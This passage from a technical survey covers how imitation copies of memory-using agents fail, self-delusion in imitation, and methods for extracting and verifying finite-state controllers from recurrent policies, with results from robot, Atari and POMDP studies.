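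Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies underuse the past. They propose past-token prediction, which trains the policy to output the actions it has already taken along with the next ones, so that it has to retain them. At run time, the policy can also generate several candidate sequences and follow the one whose past actions best match what the robot did. Going from one candidate to five raised success by about 5% on three difficult simulated tasks. On four tasks with real robots, average success was 70% with past-token prediction and 15% for policies without history. Policies with history but without past-token prediction scored near zero on three of the four.

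So one remedy hides the previous action, while the other requires the policy to reproduce it. Both findings may be right, since they concern different kinds of network. But predictability is only a rough measure of how a policy uses its past. A diffusion policy samples its actions, and that randomness alone could make them harder to predict. The measure also misses some kinds of memory. In the T-maze, the agent's previous actions are all "forward", so they don't help predict the turn. A copy could therefore match the agent's ratio exactly and still turn at random.

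### Histories missing from the recordings

*BPP*, short for Big Picture Policies (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026), attributes the problem to limited training data. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With two possible outcomes per step, ten steps allow 1,024 histories and thirty allow more than a billion. Demonstrations cover very few of these, mostly those in which little goes wrong. As soon as a copy fumbles a grasp, its history may be unlike any in its training data.

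In one of the paper's tests, a simulated robot enters the password 1112134 on a keypad whose buttons change places in every run. After pressing 1, the robot may need 1, 2 or 3 next, so it has to keep track of how many buttons it has pressed. A copy with a window of past images pressed 55.5% of the buttons correctly. The researchers then added a training loss that made the network predict the number of buttons pressed so far. Its count became more accurate on held-out demonstrations, but the paper reports that on the copy's own runs the accuracy of the count fell from 86% to 18%, when guessing among the seven possible counts would give about 14%. Correct presses fell to 19.0%.

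The network had presumably learned to recognise the count from features that appear with it in demonstrations but not in the copy's own runs. A method for reading facts out of an agent's memory may likewise work on recorded runs but fail on others.

Sobol Mark and colleagues take the result as evidence that coverage is the bottleneck and that no change of training objective will remove it. One task is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Past-token prediction is also an added loss, and it did no comparable harm in their simulations. *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (2026) reports good results from training a policy both to act and to answer questions about its video history, though the method also limits how much of that history the policy can retrieve.

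Their own remedy changes what the copy receives. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, answers a yes-or-no question about the camera view once a second, such as whether a drawer is open. Each change from no to yes marks a keyframe:

K = {t : φ(oₜ) = 1 and φ(oₜ₋₁) = 0}

where φ is the model's answer. The copy receives the current observation and the keyframes so far, and nothing else from the past. Because an answer takes three to five seconds, the training data leave out keyframes less than three seconds old. Two runs with different fumbles but the same main events now produce nearly the same input.

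On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, the keyframe policies averaged 53.6%, compared with 31.8% for past-token prediction, 14.4% for the current observation alone and 12.8% for plain history. These averages mix full successes with a partial score on one task, a stacking puzzle that the keyframe policy completed in only 2 of 18 runs. In a task with marshmallows, the plain-history policy sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration. But on a mug-swapping task, the plain-history policy caught up once it had enough demonstrations.

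A keyframe surrogate is appealing as an explanation because its memory is a short list of recognisable events. However, the researchers wrote the question for each task, so the list contains what they thought mattered. If an agent depends on something else, a surrogate built this way can't reveal it.

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, doubt that policies using plain history are so fragile. They trained nearly 200 policies, varying the task, amount of data, history length and network design. With little data, long histories lowered performance on some tasks. The drop shrank or disappeared with more data, and a design that let the policy attend to each past step separately reduced the amount of data needed. They also got a high success rate from plain history on a version of the marshmallow task with 100 demonstrations,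 though their robot and set-up were different.

One of their tasks resembles the T-maze. A robot pushes a block from one side of a table to the centre, moves away, then has to push the block back to the side it came from. The researchers measured separately how often the robot got the block to either side and how often that side was the correct one. With little data, long-history policies often failed to get the block to either side, but when they succeeded, they usually chose the correct one.

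*Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on two of its three simulated tasks, where keyframe policies remembered what they needed but made the movements badly. On the third task, which required counting cubes, all the failures were due to memory. Keyframe policies also did better when the keyframe times were shifted randomly by moderate amounts in training, which suggests that without the shifts they relied on exact timing.

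Their alternative uses the vision-language model only during training, to mark the parts of past images worth remembering. An encoder learns to compress the history into a vector from which a second network can reconstruct those parts, and the policy acts on that vector. The policy's average success rate over four tasks was 91.5%, compared with 66.8% for a keyframe method the researchers modelled on Big Picture Policies.

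They are less optimistic than Agarwal and colleagues that more data will help. In a toy task, an agent sees its target, either −1 or +1, once at a random moment and must then reach it. Copies given the full history did worse as the runs got longer, and the benefit of extra demonstrations seemed to level off. How much data is enough probably depends on the task and the network, which differed between the two groups.

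They disagree much less about held-out error. On one task, with little data and one of the weaker designs, Agarwal and colleagues found that longer histories lowered both the error on held-out demonstrations and the success rate. They caution that this result came from a single training run, but it matches what de Haan and colleagues saw in Pong.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an error that would persist even with unlimited recordings and a perfect fit to them. In its smallest example, the prize-or-frog game, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

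In the records, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. The model can predict these games perfectly: when the expert opens box 1, the prize will be there. Then the model plays the game itself. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks box 1 with probability ½. If it now updates as it would after an expert's choice, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in 1 | opened 1) = (1 × ½) ÷ (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

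The model assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, when its actual chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was because the expert's knowledge caused it, but the model's choice is not, because it came from a coin flip.

The correction is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, something set from outside, written do(a). For a hidden cause θ and an observation o, the two ways of updating are

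conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The second leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have chosen the action, so the model's belief stays at ½ until the box is open. The model still treats what it finds inside as evidence, so if it finds a frog in box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is in box 2.

Their next example shows how the error can build up. A gambling machine has five arms, one of which pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each other arm with 0.1. Suppose a model trained on the expert's games pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. If the model conditions on this pull as if the expert had made it, the weight for "arm 3 is best" is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the weight for each other arm is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The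 belief that arm 3 is best rises from 0.20 to 0.33, even though the pull failed. If the model treats the pull as an intervention, the weights are 0.25 for arm 3 and 0.75 for each other arm, and the belief falls to about 0.08.

Ortega and colleagues show three simulated games of 20 rounds for each method. The model settled on a wrong arm in two of the three games with conditioning, but with interventions it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three.

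The error arises only when the agent's choices depend on something the copy doesn't receive. Otherwise, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. The error does little harm if the observations soon reveal this hidden cause. The risk is therefore greatest when the records leave out something the agent saw, such as its instructions, the contents of a memory file or the first steps of a run.

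Suppose the T-maze records begin one step late, after the signal has disappeared, and the agent tends to walk close to the wall on the side where it will turn. A copy trained on these records can't predict which wall the agent will choose, but after that choice it can predict every later move, including the turn. Its fidelity at the junction is 100% on recorded runs, so even scoring each type of decision separately would not reveal a problem there. When the copy runs on its own, it picks a wall at random and turns toward it as if it had seen the signal, so it is right half the time.

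### Querying the agent on the copy's own runs

Recordings alone can't correct this. If the copy acts differently from the recorded agent, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to another recording that contains the copy's action doesn't help, because the hidden cause may have been different in that run.

Someone explaining an agent usually has an advantage over someone imitating a human driver, because they can run the agent again. Ortega and colleagues describe a training scheme, counterfactual teaching, that uses this kind of access. It resembles DAgger but adds a memory for each party. Applied to a surrogate, it works as follows:

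1. Start a new run and give the agent everything it would normally observe, including anything the copy can't see.
2. Have the copy choose an action from its own history.
3. Record the action that the agent would have taken at this step, and train the copy to predict it.
4. Carry out the copy's action, and update both memories with that action and the observation that follows.
5. Return to step 2 until the run ends.

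Step 4 is easy to get wrong because the agent's memory must be in the state it would have reached by going through the copy's run itself. If the explainer shows the agent only the current observation, the agent's memory is empty and its answer may be arbitrary. If the memory comes from one of the agent's own earlier runs, the agent may answer for a different signal from the one in the copy's run.

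For a recurrent network, the explainer feeds in the copy's observations one by one, with the copy's actions in place of the network's own, and lets the hidden vector update at each step. For a transformer, the explainer puts the copy's actions into the context and recomputes the keys and values. An agent with an external store needs a fresh duplicate of the store as it was at the start of the run, and must then write its own notes during the run.

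The agent's answers can still be unreliable if the copy's runs are very unlike its own. For example, a language model agent may normally write down its reasoning before each action, while a run driven by the copy would contain actions with no written reasoning. The agent might respond to the missing reasoning instead of to the situation. Runs this unlike the agent's are likely to be common early in training, when the copy still makes wild mistakes.

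The queries can help even without a hidden cause. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, DAgger with 1,000 queries brought the walker to 2,170, close to the expert's 2,428 and well above the 1,296 it reached when trained with the adversary on recordings alone. For cases of delusion, *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) recommends first learning the structure of the task from plentiful recordings, then removing the delusion with a smaller amount of training on the correct distribution.

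### Exposing a bad copy

The explainer can also use this procedure to test a copy by skipping the training. Suppose the light is red for the first 60 of the 100 decisions in the traffic-light recording. The copy that repeats its last action has a fidelity of 99% on the recording. On its own run, it brakes at every step, while the agent, queried at each step, would drive in the last 40, so fidelity drops to 60%.

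If the agent is no longer available, recordings can still reveal a copy that simply repeats the agent's last action. The explainer can score the copy only at the steps where the agent's action changes, and compare its overall fidelity with that of a rule that always repeats the last action. The traffic-light copy would score zero on the first test and tie with the rule on the second. Neither test would detect the copy that hugs the wall.

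A stronger test keeps most of the history the same and changes the one thing that should affect the decision. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, built such a test for self-driving software from the Waymo Open Dataset of recorded traffic. They pair one second of a car's movement with several destinations that require the car to go straight, turn or change lanes. A planner that only extends the car's past motion will do badly on most of them. The equivalent in the T-maze is to test the copy with each signal while keeping every other observation the same.

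The reverse test changes something that should not matter. The explainer can show the agent and the copy the same road with the brake light on and then off. If only the copy's action changes, the copy depends on a cue that the agent ignores. A copy trained on T-mazes of a single length may have learned to turn after nine steps, whether or not it is at the junction. Testing it in a longer corridor would reveal this.

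There are usually too many possible cues to test each one, so de Haan and colleagues train a single network that can act with any subset of its inputs hidden. They run it and query the expert in the states where the network's action depends most on which inputs are hidden. The subset of inputs that best predicts the expert's answers indicates which inputs the expert uses. The method requires inputs that separate cleanly into distinct features. Wen and colleagues could not run it on two of their six robots because the observations had too many dimensions. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the state in which a run begins and uses the results to decide which inputs to hide from the copy, without querying the expert. It demonstrates this only on two simple control tasks.

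In all of these tests, the explainer should score the copy's choice separately from its execution, as Agarwal and colleagues did with the returned block. A copy that heads for the correct side has probably used the past correctly even if it drops the block, while one that smoothly delivers the block to the wrong side has not.

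## Extracting a finite-state machine from a recurrent policy

The copies in the previous section had to learn from recordings which parts of the history mattered, and they often learned the wrong ones. A recurrent agent has already compressed its history into a hidden vector, which gives researchers another starting point. The vector can take infinitely many values, but the agent may need only a few distinct memories. If so, a researcher can replace the vector with a small set of memory nodes and write out the whole policy as a finite-state controller.

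Some methods get the machine's states by mapping the network's hidden vector to a small set of codes, while others infer the states from the network's behaviour without inspecting its internals.

### Moore and Mealy machines

Finite-state controllers come in two standard forms. In a Mealy machine, the action depends on both the memory node and the current observation. In a Moore machine, each node has one fixed action. The observation moves the machine to a new node, and the agent takes that node's action.

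As a Mealy machine, the T-maze controller needs two nodes, L and R:

| Node | Left signal | Right signal | Corridor | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | forward, go to L | forward, go to R | forward, stay in L | turn left |
| R | forward, go to L | forward, go to R | forward, stay in R | turn right |

It can start in either node, because the signal at the first step sets the right one.

The Moore version needs four nodes: two that go forward (one for each signal), one that turns left and one that turns right. The memory is still one bit, so the size of a Moore machine overstates how much the agent remembers. A memoryless policy with three possible actions needs three Moore nodes but only one Mealy node. A Moore machine uses memory if the same observation leads to different nodes depending on the previous node.

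### Forcing the hidden vector into codes

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extract Moore machines with a method they call quantized bottleneck insertion:

1. Run the trained network. At every step, record its hidden vector and the features it computes from the observation, such as a short numerical summary of a game screen.
2. Train one autoencoder on the hidden vectors and another on the features. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code, then reconstructs the input from the code. Here each unit of the code can only be −1, 0 or 1.
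3. Insert both autoencoders into the network. The features now pass through one of them before they reach the recurrent layer, and the hidden vector passes through the other on its way to the next step.
4. If the modified network performs worse, fine-tune it on the recorded runs to match the original's action probabilities.
5. Run the modified network and tabulate what happens: the old memory code, the feature code, the new memory code and the action.
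6. Minimize the table. Merge memory codes that lead to the same actions whatever the agent observes next, and merge feature codes that always have the same effect.

With an encoder E and a decoder D, each autoencoder computes

b(x) = D(quantize(E(x)))

Rounding to three values gives training no useful gradient, so the researchers let the gradient pass through as if the rounding were not there. The usual activation function, tanh, is steep around zero, which makes it hard for a unit to settle on the value 0. They replaced it with

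φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

which is flat at zero. In the fine-tuning step, matching the original's probabilities was much more stable than training the network to repeat its chosen actions.

A code with 64 units has about 3 × 10³⁰ possible values, but only those that occur in the runs enter the table. Minimization, the last step, usually shrinks the table a great deal further. The T-maze networks that Lambrechts and colleagues studied tracked the agent's position as well as the signal, so a bottleneck would probably give different codes to different corridor cells. All the cells after a left signal require the same future behaviour, so minimization would merge their codes into one node. The finished machine therefore shows how much memory the behaviour requires, but it omits whatever else the hidden vector contains, which a later section covers.

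### Tests with known answers

Koul and colleagues first tried the method on tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine. In each task, the environment switches among four hidden modes, and the agent must choose the action that matches the current mode. In Amnesia, every observation reveals the mode, so the agent needs no memory. In Blind, the observations reveal nothing, but the modes follow a fixed sequence, so the agent can track them by counting steps. In Tracker, an observation reveals the mode only at the moment it changes, so the agent has to remember the mode and count how long it has lasted.

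They extracted twelve machines, using four combinations of code sizes on each task. Eleven exactly matched the known machines, with four states for Amnesia and ten each for Blind and Tracker. The tables also showed how the agents used memory. In the Amnesia machine, the observation alone determines the next state. The Blind machine has a single observation symbol, so nothing the agent sees can affect what it does.

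The exception was Tracker with the smallest codes, which gave a machine with 50 states and 98% accuracy. The network still performed perfectly with either autoencoder inserted alone, and mistakes occurred only when the reconstruction errors of both combined.

The Tomita grammars are seven rules for strings of zeros and ones, such as "no three zeros in a row", and are a common benchmark for this kind of extraction. The network reads a string and accepts or rejects it. For five of the seven rules, the method recovered the known machine with both code sizes. For a rule that requires even numbers of both zeros and ones, the larger code gave the correct four states, while the smaller one gave 115 states and 96% accuracy. The remaining rule requires the numbers of zeros and ones to differ by a multiple of three, which takes three states. The network had learned this rule with only 99% accuracy,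 and the extracted machines had 11 and 12 states. An unexpectedly large machine can therefore mean that the code is too small or that the network didn't learn the rule perfectly.

### Six Atari games

Nobody knew in advance what the machines for Atari games would look like. To make the recordings more varied, Koul and colleagues ran each agent normally for a random number of steps, then replaced 30% of its choices with random ones. The ranges below cover four combinations of code sizes.

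| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States | Observation symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The smallest Pong machine has three states, one for each action, and ten observation symbols. Each symbol leads to the same state whatever the previous state was, so the agent plays a perfect game without memory. This is the case mentioned earlier in which a memoryless surrogate loses almost nothing. The result is a little surprising because a single Pong image doesn't show which way the ball is moving. The likely reason is that these versions of the games are deterministic, so if the same rallies recur, the ball's position may be enough to predict its path.

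In Bowling, by contrast, the machine has only one observation symbol, so the agent ignores the screen. It plays an opening sequence of actions, then repeats a loop. The researchers point out that this is hard to tell from watching the agent play. The Freeway agent is simpler still, since it always goes up. These findings would worry anyone planning to use these agents in a game that varied.

On Breakout, the machine scores at most 423 after fine-tuning, up from between 25 and 85 before it, while the network scores 773. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The network presses it, but the machine doesn't, so the game times out. Koul and colleagues trace the losses on both Breakout and Space Invaders to rare situations that the autoencoders reconstruct badly. Such situations contribute little to the average error that an autoencoder is trained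 to minimize. The missing button press would also barely lower a fidelity score, as with a wrong turn in a long T-maze.

Koul and colleagues reported game scores but did not measure how often the machine and the original network chose the same action. Two players can both score 21 points in Pong with different moves, so equal scores are limited evidence that the machine copies the network faithfully.

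A small machine is not necessarily readable. Its states and symbols are arbitrary codes, and the researchers did not try to work out what they meant. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) starts from the same kind of machine, and the next section covers the reductions and decision trees that make such a machine readable.

### Learning the machine by asking questions

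Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) can learn a finite-state machine without access to its internal structure, using two kinds of query. A membership query returns the machine's response to a particular input sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a complete proposed machine is correct and, if it is not, returns a counterexample, which is an input sequence on which the two machines differ.

L* keeps a table with histories as rows and possible continuations as columns. Each cell records the agent's response to the history followed by the continuation, and histories with identical rows count as the same state. In the T-maze, suppose the only continuation so far is "reach the junction". The agent turns left after a left signal and right after a right signal, so these two histories need separate states. A left signal followed by a corridor cell gives the same response as the left signal alone,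 so it needs no new state. Once every further observation leads to a state already in the table, L* builds a candidate machine. A counterexample to that machine provides a new continuation that splits a state in two, and the process repeats.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applies these queries to recurrent networks that accept or reject strings. For an agent, the equivalent query returns the action it takes after a sequence of observations. Each membership query takes a single run of the network (*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, 2020). The number of queries is also manageable, and the bound on it does not include the length of the hidden vector. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) shows that L#, a later relative of L*, needs on the order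 of kn² + n log m queries for a Mealy machine with n states, k possible inputs and counterexamples of up to m symbols.

Equivalence queries are the hard part, because no one can try every possible sequence. Weiss and colleagues answer them approximately by dividing the space of hidden vectors into regions, starting with just one, and treating each region as a state of a second, cruder machine. They then look for a sequence on which the crude machine and the L* machine disagree, and run the network on it. If the L* machine is wrong, the sequence is a counterexample. If the crude machine is wrong, they split a region and compare again. Even when the two machines agree, both may still differ from the network, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't guarantee equivalence.

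The method recovered all seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds each. For networks trained on random ten-state machines, the extracted automata agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of test strings on average, even when the strings were 1,000 symbols long.

Extracting a finite-state machine can't succeed when the task needs unbounded memory. To check whether parentheses balance, a program must count how many are still open, and a finite-state machine can't count without limit. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on this task with up to 11 levels of nesting. Each automaton that L* produced was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample added one more level. The automata had reached eight levels when progress stopped. Someone who looked at only one of them would see a fixed list of depths and might miss that the network was counting.

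One of the later counterexamples was a string with unbalanced parentheses, which the network wrongly accepted even though it had classified all of its more than 44,000 training strings correctly. Another network recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy in training and testing, but it also wrongly accepted "25.net". Extraction from that network failed: after three minutes L* had produced a 134-state automaton that was hardly better than guessing on the training data, and the next refinement timed out.

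The reason is that L* can query any sequence. For the T-maze, it might query what the agent does at a junction before it has seen a signal, or after it has seen both. The network isn't trained to handle such impossible histories consistently, so the learner may add many states to describe behaviour that never occurs in normal use. This helps with finding bugs, since an attacker or an unusual environment might supply such inputs, but it can make a simple agent's normal behaviour look much more complicated than it is. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) applies an L*-style learner to robot trajectories instead. In its walk-through on a small grid, counterexamples add two separate routes to the machine, which then merge into one state when they reach the same cell.

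### Learning the machine from recorded runs

Alergia, an algorithm from 1994, needs only a collection of runs. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that produces stochastic Mealy machines, in which each action and each change of node has a probability:

1. Arrange the runs in a tree. Runs that begin alike share a branch until they differ.
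2. Compare pairs of nodes in the tree. If the agent's actions after the same later observations are statistically indistinguishable, merge the nodes.
3. When no more merges are possible, estimate the probabilities from the counts.

The T-maze tree divides at the signal into two long branches. The corridor nodes on the left branch all have the same future, which is to go forward in the corridor and turn left at the junction, so they merge into one node. The corridor nodes on the right branch merge into another. The two merged nodes stay separate because their futures differ at the junction.

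Given unlimited data, Alergia converges to the controller underlying the network's policy, if one exists. But its statistical test can miss a real difference when data is limited. If only a few recorded runs reached the junction, for example, Alergia might merge the two branches and lose the signal. Rare situations are therefore a problem for this method too, though for a different reason than in Breakout.

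Comparing futures is essential for agents with memory. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule to build machines from the logs of language model agents. It reduces each message to an activity, such as "search" or "edit", and merges all the tree nodes that end in the same activity. The resulting machines had only 7 to 43 states on twelve datasets and could replay nearly every step of held-out logs. They also helped to predict which runs would fail. But each state records only the latest activity. In a T-maze, the state for "forward" would allow a turn in either direction after either signal, yet the machine would replay every log perfectly. Alergia needed up to six times as many states to replay the same logs equally well, and some of the extra states may record history that the simpler rule discards.

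*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) still uses Alergia for language model agents, but a language model first sorts the raw steps into categories. The learned states can therefore still depend on earlier events.

### Lexpop

Hudák and colleagues use Alergia within a system called Lexpop. Given a task whose POMDP is fully known, Lexpop trains an LSTM network on the task by reinforcement learning, extracts a controller from about a million recorded steps, and calculates exactly how well the controller performs.

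Their alternative to Alergia is the self-interpretable Gumbel softmax network, or SIG. This is a second neural network that learns to predict the first one's recorded actions but can carry only one of a fixed number of memory nodes from step to step. In Koul's method each additional code unit triples the number of possible codes, whereas here the user sets the maximum number of nodes directly. At each step, SIG computes a score for every node and picks the next one at random, with higher-scoring nodes more likely. A random pick has no gradient, so during training SIG uses a blend of nodes:

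y = softmax((p + g) ÷ τ)

Here p contains the scores, g is random noise from a Gumbel distribution and τ is a temperature. As τ falls towards zero, the blend approaches a single node. After training, the researchers feed the controller every combination of node and observation, read off the probabilities of each action and next node, and delete any nodes it can never reach.

The table shows average results over ten training runs on seven tasks. Higher values are better for every task. Saynt is an established solver that builds controllers directly from the task model.

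| Task | States in the task | Saynt | Recurrent network | Alergia (nodes) | SIG (3 nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
| Rocks | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| Network, smaller | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 |
| Network, larger | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| Intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
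| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

Both kinds of controller perform close to the network. Saynt does much better than Lexpop on Rocks, but Lexpop does better on the five largest tasks. On the biggest of these, Saynt barely improved on the memoryless policy it started with. Lexpop's training on the five tasks took about 23 minutes, and extraction took between two and eight minutes.

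The controller has three nodes, the maximum the researchers allowed, so its size doesn't show that the agent has three memories. Hudák and colleagues also designed SIG to do as much as it could without memory, giving it a larger network than the original and adding random interference to its recurrent layer during training. The results therefore show that these tasks need little memory, but not how much the original agent uses. Since the researchers compared values instead of individual decisions, the controller may also sometimes act differently from the original agent.

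In a harder set of experiments, a single controller had to handle many variants of a task. On one task, with moving obstacles and 7,056 variants, the gap between the controller and the network widened as the network improved. When the researchers replaced the controller's discrete nodes with a continuous memory, it matched the network again. The gap therefore came from limiting the controller to at most ten nodes.

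### Checking a controller exactly

A recurrent network's hidden vector has infinitely many possible values, so in practice researchers estimate its performance by running it many times. A controller has a few nodes, which makes an exact calculation possible if the task model is known. One treats each pair of a task state s and a memory node n as a single combined state. When the agent receives observation z in state s, the probability of moving to the pair (s′, n′) is

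P(s′, n′ | s, n) = η(n′ | n, z) × Σₐ δ(a | n, z) T(s′ | s, a)

where δ gives the controller's action probabilities, η gives the probabilities of its next node, and T is the task's transition function. No choices remain, because the controller has made them all. The result is a Markov chain, a system in which the next state depends only on the present one, and its long-run probabilities follow from a set of linear equations. Software called a probabilistic model checker solves them.

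Suppose an imperfect extraction produced a T-maze controller that switches between L and R with probability 0.01 at every corridor step. Each single update is 99% accurate. After 50 corridor steps, though, the probability of being in the correct node is

(1 + 0.98⁵⁰) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.68

so the agent turns the wrong way in almost a third of its runs. A test of individual steps would probably overlook this, while the exact calculation shows how the errors accumulate. It would also expose the copycat policies of the previous section, because it follows the controller's own runs and not the recorded ones.

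Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, extract a controller with Koul's method and check it against requirements written in temporal logic, such as "reach the goal without ever hitting an obstacle" or "keep returning to A and then B". If the controller fails, the model checker identifies the pairs of task state and memory node from which the agent is too likely to violate the requirement.

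The failure could have two causes, which call for different repairs. The network may not have learned what to do in those situations, or the controller may have too few nodes to reproduce what the network learned. To decide between them, Carr and colleagues look at how random the controller's choices are at the critical pairs. If μ(a) is the probability of action a, the entropy is

H = −Σₐ μ(a) log μ(a)

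with the base of the logarithm equal to the number of actions, so that H is 0 when the controller always takes the same action and 1 when all actions are equally likely. A high average suggests that the network is guessing, so they generate new training runs that start from the critical states and retrain it. A low average means that the controller is sure of a bad choice, so they allow it more memory and extract it again.

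In their small example, three starting states look identical to the agent, which must reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always goes up reaches the goal from only one of these states, so its success probability is 1/3. Its entropy is zero, which indicates that it needs more memory. A two-node controller can go up first and then down, which meets the requirement.

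The entropy rule is only a heuristic. A network can assign high probability to a wrong action, and extra nodes would then reproduce its mistake more accurately. Random action choice may also be part of a good policy.

In the main test, an agent crosses a grid with fixed and moving obstacles. On a 4 × 4 grid, the extracted controller succeeded with probability 0.92, compared with 0.93 for a conventional solver. The solver ran out of memory on larger grids. The extraction method reached 0.97 on a 30 × 30 grid with about four million states and ran out of time at 40 × 40. On most tasks, increasing the number of memory nodes beyond six to eight brought little improvement. The check took under 1% of the running time on a 5 × 5 grid, but its share grew with the size of the task.

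*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, an earlier paper by Carr, Jansen and Topcu, compared extracted memory with memory designed by hand. On a 25 × 25 grid where the agent can recognise only the goal, the extracted controller needed about 35 steps on average, compared with 531 for the handmade one. On the smallest mazes, the handmade design was slightly better.

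### What the guarantee covers

The result of an exact check applies to the extracted controller in the modelled task. Carr and colleagues state that it does not directly carry over to the recurrent network. This may not matter to someone who wants a safe agent, because they can use the controller instead of the network. But someone who has to explain or approve the network itself still needs to know how much the controller and the network can differ.

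When the recurrent policy and the extracted machine are both deterministic, the same random events in the environment give them identical runs until they first choose different actions. The probability of any outcome, such as a collision, can therefore differ between them by at most the probability that they disagree somewhere in the run.

This bound is weak for long runs. Suppose the controller has a fidelity of 99.9% and its disagreements with the network are independent. In a run of 500 steps, the chance of at least one disagreement is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. If the model checker proved that the controller crashes in 1% of runs, the network could still crash in as many as 40%. The real difference is probably much smaller, since most disagreements do no harm. However, the missing button press in Breakout cut the score by almost half.

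An explainer can estimate how likely the network and the controller are to disagree by querying the network on the controller's runs, as in the previous section. That estimate comes from a sample, so it can miss a rare disagreement even when the controller's crash rate is computed exactly.

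## Making an extracted controller readable

A model checker can show how often an extracted controller reaches its goal, but not what the controller's memory nodes mean. Koul and Fern, who helped extract the Atari machines, later concluded that making the machines so small had made them harder to understand.

### What minimization hides

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues object to minimization, the last step of the extraction, because it merges states that may have nothing in common except the actions that follow from them. In Ms. Pac-Man, one state of the minimized machine has no sensible description because it covers a frame from early in the game, a quiet moment in the middle, a moment when a ghost is very close, and a frame from near the end.

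The researchers count decision points, which are states where the observation determines what comes next. Minimization removes most of the states, but nearly every state left is a decision point:

| Game | States before | Decision points before | States after | Decision points after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Breakout | 2,479 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Bowling | 608 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
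| Pong | 383 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The original Boxing machine follows a fixed sequence of states regardless of what is on the screen, yet its minimized version seems to depend on the screen at every step. This can happen because the recordings cover only a few combinations of state and observation. The minimization algorithm can fill in the rest arbitrarily, so it merges any states that never conflict in the recordings. After merging, only the observation determines which state comes next.

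The same thing would happen in a T-maze with a corridor of fixed length. Before minimization, each signal leads to a chain of nine "forward" states followed by a turn, and the only decision point is at the start. The agent might turn because it recognises the junction or because it has counted to nine. Minimization merges each chain into one node that the machine leaves when it observes the junction. A reader would conclude that the agent recognises the junction, although the recordings don't rule out counting.

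This also complicates the earlier finding that the Pong agent needs no memory. The unminimized Pong machine in the table has no decision points, which suggests that the agent needs no observations. Both can be true in a deterministic game, because the number of steps taken determines what is on the screen. Neither machine shows whether the network relies on memory or observations.

### Keeping the decision points

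Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the unminimized machine and simplify only the way it is drawn:

1. Replace each run of states without a decision point with a single arrow, labelled with its length.
2. Unroll loops that the agent goes round only once per visit, since they look like decisions but aren't.
3. Merge parallel arrows between the same two states into one, labelled with the number of observations it stands for.
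4. Replace the stretches before and after actual play, where actions have no effect, with single arrows. A person has to mark where these stretches begin and end.

One Pong machine with 384 states reduces to a diagram with a single decision point. The agent reaches that point once per round and enters one of three loops.

To find out what separates two branches, the researchers take an observation that led to each, o₁ and o₂, and find the features in which their codes differ. They then use integrated gradients, a standard method that divides a change in a network's output among the pixels of an image. The method normally compares an image with a blank or noisy one, but here it compares the two observations with each other. For each differing feature f, the scores satisfy

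Σᵢ Sᵢ(o₁, o₂) = f(o₁) − f(o₂)

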